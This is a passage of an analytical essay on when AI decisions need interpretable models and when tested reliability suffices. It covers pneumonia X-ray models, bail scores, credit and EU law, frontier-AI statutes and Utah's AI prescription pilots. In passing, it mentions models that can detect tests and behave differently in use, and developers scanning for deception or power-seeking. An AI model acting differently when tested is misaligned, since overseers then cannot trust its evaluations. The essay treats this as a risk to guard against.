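Several philosophers and medical researchers conclude that tested reliability matters more than understanding. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Many treatments backed by a convincing theory have also turned out to be useless or harmful. Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve those goals more directly. For example, an auditor can compare a lender's decisions across groups to check for discrimination.

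In the passages of *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021) that Error Statistics quotes, Boris Babic and colleagues advise regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users work with it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. This is a strong position, because such a trial measures the outcome people care about and includes the users' mistakes. The apartment experiments support it. Most people would have expected the visible formula to help, and only a test revealed that it could do harm, so a readable model needs testing as much as an opaque one does.

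The usual reply is that a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons and then fail when conditions change. The standard example comes from John Zech and colleagues (2018), who trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one of the original systems and only 1.2% from the other, so a model could reach an AUC of 0.861 just by recognizing where an image came from. One clue available to the network was the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. Staff bring these machines to patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the word indicates how ill the patient is without describing the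 lungs.

Testing at the third hospital system, as advocates of reliability recommend, exposed this problem. More tests at the first two would not have exposed it, and even the test at the third could not identify the cause. Someone who knows that a network relies on the labels can predict that it will fail wherever the labels differ, without having to test it again at every hospital. Finding the cause does not always require an interpretable model, since after-the-fact heat maps can draw attention to a printed word, and some interpretable models would not reveal it. A prototype network that highlights the word "portable" would reveal the problem, but one that relies on compression marks would highlight an ordinary patch of lung.

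Testing also requires many trials when failures are rare. If a system has no failures in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 tasks without such a failure, and a new version would need new tests. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of models that can detect tests.

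Recidivism scores are difficult to check because each test takes two or three years. Suppose the police start arresting people for minor drug offenses. Anyone who reads the Broward rule list can see at once that more people will pass the threshold of three prior offenses without having become more dangerous. With a secret model, the first sign might be a rise in mistaken detentions, which nobody can observe directly.

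### Checking the output instead

If people can check an answer, they may not need to understand the system that produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No one has to read the 17 million lines or know how Claude arrived at them. People do have to trust the checking program, which is far smaller than the proof, and make sure that the statement it checked is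 the Riemann hypothesis.

Few outputs can be checked so completely. Tests of a computer program, for example, cover only the cases that someone thought of. Checks also help only if people make them, and in the experiment with factual questions, participants opened a link in only 26% of the cases where they had one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Some of that difference may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who did not.

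A judge has no such check on a forecast about a defendant when making the decision. The outcome comes later, and if the court detains the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended. If a man with a 73% risk is released and does not reoffend, that does not prove the score wrong, since it implies that 27 in 100 such people will not. People can check the forecasts as a group, years later. For a single forecast, they can check only the inputs, the arithmetic and the rule, and for that they need a model they can read.

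### When understanding is worth paying for

A readable score can be less accurate than a secret one and still lead to more correct decisions, if people who can read it catch enough mistakes. Suppose the readable score is one percentage point less accurate, so that it makes 10 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants. Suppose also that lawyers who can read it uncover 20 wrong results that they would have missed with the secret score, while judges who adjust it turn 5 right results into wrong ones. The readable score then leads to 5 more correct decisions than the secret one. If the lawyers uncover only 10 wrong results, it leads to 5 fewer. These numbers are invented, but someone could measure the real ones by giving each model to similar users and comparing their final decisions. The calculation leaves out any right that a defendant has to an explanation, which is a separate reason for transparency.

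As a rule of thumb, an interpretable model is worth some loss of accuracy when nobody can check the output before acting on it and a particular person has the time, knowledge and authority to use the understanding it provides. It should add no more mistakes than that person is likely to prevent. An interpretable bail score passes easily, because it loses almost no accuracy and the defendant has every reason to look for errors. A model that searches for formal proofs does not need to be readable, because its proofs can be checked. AsymMirai could pass if radiologists catch enough of its bad scores to make up for its lower accuracy, which only a trial can establish. For an agent that makes payments, having a person approve each large payment probably sacrifices less than making the agent readable, provided that the person actually looks.

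## What could the law demand of frontier systems in high-stakes roles?

Rudin proposes two legal rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would ban deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box despite an equally accurate transparent rival could then count as a form of false advertising. The second would allow an organization to introduce a black box but require it to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The seller would then at least have to try those methods, and buyers could judge whether any extra accuracy is worth the opacity.

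Neither rule forces anyone to use a less accurate model, so the rules' effect depends on whether a rival model exists and who has to look for one.

### The two proposals applied to three jobs

| Job | Interpretable rival | Effect of the ban | Effect of the reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk score | Several, about as accurate | Removes secret or complex scores that do no better | Courts learn that a points score does about as well |
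| Mammogram reader | One with a readable last step, slightly less accurate | None | Hospitals learn how much accuracy they would lose |
| Language-model agent that prepares case files | None | None | The seller can report only on parts of the job |

Even for the risk score, a legislature would have to define "equally well". Suppose it means accuracy within one percentage point. If two models are each right about 66% of the time and their errors are independent, measuring the difference that precisely takes about 17,000 defendants, or fewer if the models tend to make the same mistakes. The Broward County file has 7,214. On a small test set, a readable score that is two points worse can look equal, and the ban would then remove the better model. A seller with a very large test set could prove a lead of a tenth of a point and escape the ban. The law would need to fix the margin and the size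 of the test in advance. It would also have to allow for readable models discovered later, since officials had used COMPAS for years before anyone published the three-line rule list.

The mammogram reader shows why these definitions matter. AsymMirai's developers described its performance as similar to Mirai's, but it was measurably worse. A regulator who took "similar" to mean "equal" would have required hospitals to use the less accurate model. The definition of "interpretable" matters just as much. Rudin wants a broad definition, adapted to each field. Under a strict one, AsymMirai would not count as interpretable because people can read only its last step, so the ban could never apply to mammography. A broad definition would let the ban cover more black boxes, but patients would be guaranteed less interpretability.

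A case-file agent might collect police reports and court records, put them in order and draft a memorandum for the judge. Nobody has built an interpretable system that can do this, so the ban would allow a company to sell such an agent, even though it would stop another from selling a secret six-input formula that is far easier to understand. A seller might even avoid the ban by building the risk score into the agent. But if the memorandum ends with "high risk of reoffending", it contains a forecast, and an interpretable alternative exists for that forecast. The ban would work better if it applied to each prediction instead of each product. The agent could then summarize the file, but the forecast would have to come from an interpretable score.

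The reporting duty can apply in the same way to parts of the agent's work. A seller could report how often readable code finds the right dates and arrest counts, and how much the agent improves on it. For the memorandum as a whole, the seller could only list what it had tried.

Both proposals leave most of the search for an interpretable model to the seller, who knows the task best but profits from finding nothing. The seller can easily make a half-hearted attempt by running an old algorithm such as CART and reporting that interpretable models fall short. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to encourage more care, but critics need the data to repeat the search. They had it for COMPAS because ProPublica had collected and shared the records. Privacy rules restrict the sharing of mammograms, and AsymMirai's developers also needed Mirai's own image network, which a company could refuse to share.

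Rudin suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and then releasing the models to the public. That might attract academics and charities, who would have a reason to search hard for such models. A court system or health service could go further and keep its own test set, inviting anyone to submit a readable model. For the case-file agent, someone would first have to decide what makes a memorandum good, because a test set can't determine that.

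### What people can demand when a decision affects them

Existing law requires less than either proposal. None of the rules in this table requires an interpretable model, and the Wisconsin decision does not even require an explanation.

| Rule | What someone must receive | Where or when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* (2016) | A warning to the judge about the score's limits | Sentencing in Wisconsin |
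| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific main reasons for a refusal | Credit in the United States |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) | An intelligible account of how an automated decision used the person's data | European Union |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough information for the organization using a system to interpret its output | EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
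| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | EU, formally from August 2026 |

Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of the score, partly because he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into it. But Glenn Rodríguez found in New York that someone who spots a wrong answer cannot show how much it mattered without knowing the formula's weights.

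The Wisconsin court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing the score to include a warning that, among other things, the formula is secret, the score is based on data about groups, and some studies have raised doubts about whether it is fair to minority defendants. The warning gives judges a reason to be careful, but they can't use it to identify which scores are wrong.

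American credit law requires more. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, and "your score was too low" is not enough. Under the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which comes close to requiring faithful explanations.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways to find the reasons. In one, which suits a points score well, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. If an applicant gets 10 points for credit history where those people average 25, and 18 for income where they average 20, the main reason is credit history. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate the reasons with an after-the-fact method, which may get them wrong.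 In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a complex model was no excuse for failing to give accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and its regulation.

The rule lets lenders use an opaque model only if they can give accurate reasons for their decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore slightly overstated the point in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) when he called opacity "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments. However, applicants have almost no way to test whether the reasons they receive are accurate.

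Rudin noted in 2018 that the EU's GDPR required only an explanation, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. A company that believes this would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two interests, whereas in Wisconsin the software company was able to keep its method secret.

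The court also said that providing a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, so publishing a model satisfies the rule only if the person can understand it. It might be enough, however, to tell people how a change in their data would have changed the result. Rudin doubts that such counterfactual explanations suffice for high-stakes decisions. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be true without showing an applicant how the model would weigh a fact outside the database, such as a new job.

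### The EU's AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. An interpretable model would be one way to comply, but instructions that explain what a score means and where it tends to fail may be another. The EU postponed this duty in July 2026. Under *Article 113* of the amended act, it now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as justice and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

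*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization that made a decision if a listed high-risk system contributed to it and the decision seriously affects them. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, this right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The organization must explain the system's role in the decision, which may reveal little about how the system reached its output.

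It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the amendments kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only particular duties. They did not postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless someone later changes them significantly. Read literally, this leaves the right with little or nothing to apply to before December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

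The act treats the three jobs differently. A court's risk score can fall under Annex III, so a defendant could eventually ask for an explanation. A mammogram reader is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, which puts it outside Annex III, so Article 86 gives the patient no such right. The case-file agent is harder to classify. Annex III includes systems that help judges research facts and law, but the act exempts some that only do preparatory work, provided they do not profile people. Under the amending law, a company that relies on this exemption must still document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show regulators the assessment if they ask. An agent that draws conclusions about a defendant's character or likely behavior would probably be profiling, and so could not use the exemption.

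The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order some companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. This power covers systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, so it could reach a frontier developer that sells its own case-file agent. But the office can only obtain explanations that the developer is able to give.

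### Laws for frontier developers

Laws aimed at the developers of frontier models mainly address large-scale harm, and they do not give defendants or patients a right to an explanation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these duties includes making a model interpretable or explaining an individual output. A framework may describe how the company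 studies its models' internals, and an auditor may check whether the company did what it described.

This is roughly what Amodei recommended in 2025. He called it "basically unacceptable" for people to remain totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He wanted a kind of MRI scan for AI that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power before release, and expected a reliable version within five to ten years. But he opposed making such scans compulsory, because it was not clear what a law should tell companies to do. He proposed instead requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability in testing.

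His objection to a mandate is still reasonable, because a company could comply and learn little about its model. Suppose a law required developers to explain 99% of the variation in a model's activations. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan tested on Qwen-2.5-7B would meet that standard, although they failed to explain a third of the variation outside one dominant direction.

By June 2026, Amodei no longer considered disclosure sufficient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing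 and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the industry's overall pace. The essay says that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it, but interpretability is not one of the five principles.

The closest principle would give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. If that access includes the model's internals and training data, it could achieve more than a rule that prescribes a particular method. In the audit of a deliberately flawed model, only the teams with such access succeeded.

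These are still proposals. Stanton reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, promise to make AI legislation a priority, but one expert expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. The proposals also come from an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. In the 2025 essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations. However, he argued against a compulsory scan, which might have increased that advantage.

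Amodei's position on liability fits well with Rudin's. Rudin complains that a prisoner may suffer for years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety regulations, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without telling them how to build their models. But it may work badly for black boxes, because an injured person has to show what the company did wrong and may be unable to find out.

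### Utah's alternative

Since October 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The state limits what the system can do and requires physicians to check the results, and neither safeguard depends on anyone understanding how the system works.

Nolla Health's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

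The short list limits how much harm a wrong answer can do, whatever happens inside the model. The stages provide only a little evidence before the supervision loosens. If the first 100 patients include no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 0.6% if the first 500 include none. That may be acceptable for a skin cream but would not be for jail, and detention would also hide many of the errors.

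The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. Nolla may not advertise the arrangement as a state endorsement. The agreement lasts for 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal.

Utah's medical licensing board has objected to an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board strongly recommended in April that the state suspend the pilot. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go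 without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must refer certain difficult cases to a physician, such as those with conflicting information, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The state went on to approve more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three new ones in October, including another for refills.

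The board's objection points to a weakness in checking outputs. A prescription renewal can look correct when the problem is something the system never asked about, and a reviewer who sees only the prescription and the patient's answers may miss it too. Interpretability would help only if it showed which facts the system failed to consider, as a points score does.

A court could adapt Utah's approach by letting a case-file agent index documents, build timelines and quote passages with page references, but not assess the defendant's honesty or recommend a sentence. Clerks could check every file at first and a random sample later. They would have to check for wrong quotations and read some of the original files in full to find documents the agent omitted. Limiting the agent this way would make a frontier model less useful, since a drafted argument would help the court more than an index.

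### How strict should the law be?

A stricter rule than Rudin's would require an interpretable model for certain decisions even when a black box is more accurate. The best argument for it is that companies would have to develop interpretable models to have anything to sell for those decisions. If they may sell a black box whenever no interpretable model matches its accuracy, they gain by not finding one. Rudin argues that the search for such models has been neglected because researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable modeling, and common software offers little help with it. When the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model also outweighs the extra work for analysts.

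Rudin's example of what goes wrong without such pressure is BreezoMeter, whose air-quality model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air "good" when other models showed it was dangerous and people were reporting ash on their cars. The government's free, well-tested index would have given a reliable answer. Because BreezoMeter's model was secret, Rudin writes, outsiders will never learn why it failed.

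Companies sometimes reply that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward only real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score also become more creditworthy. This works for paying off debts but less well for an agent that reads documents, since a defendant who knew which phrases it treated as signs of remorse could simply write them.

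The main argument against a strict rule is that accuracy also protects people. If Mirai identifies more of the women who will develop cancer, banning it would harm some patients so that all of them could have a partly readable score. Rudin also warns that even the milder ban, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from developing useful products.

A strict rule would also give companies a reason to relabel their models as interpretable. Steerling-8B attributes 88% of a typical prediction to "concepts", but many of these have no names. A developer could present such a figure to a regulator as proof of interpretability. A broad legal definition would make this easier, but a narrow one would exclude every current language model from the decisions the law covers.

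For bail, sentencing and parole forecasts, the strict rule seems right, because it sacrifices little or no accuracy and the person affected has a strong claim to the real reasons. For mammography, the reporting duty is better, together with trials that measure how well radiologists perform with each model. A law on case-file agents cannot yet require an interpretable model. It could, however, forbid the agent from making forecasts about the defendant, require a page reference for every factual statement, and give the defense the same file and the same agent to search it.
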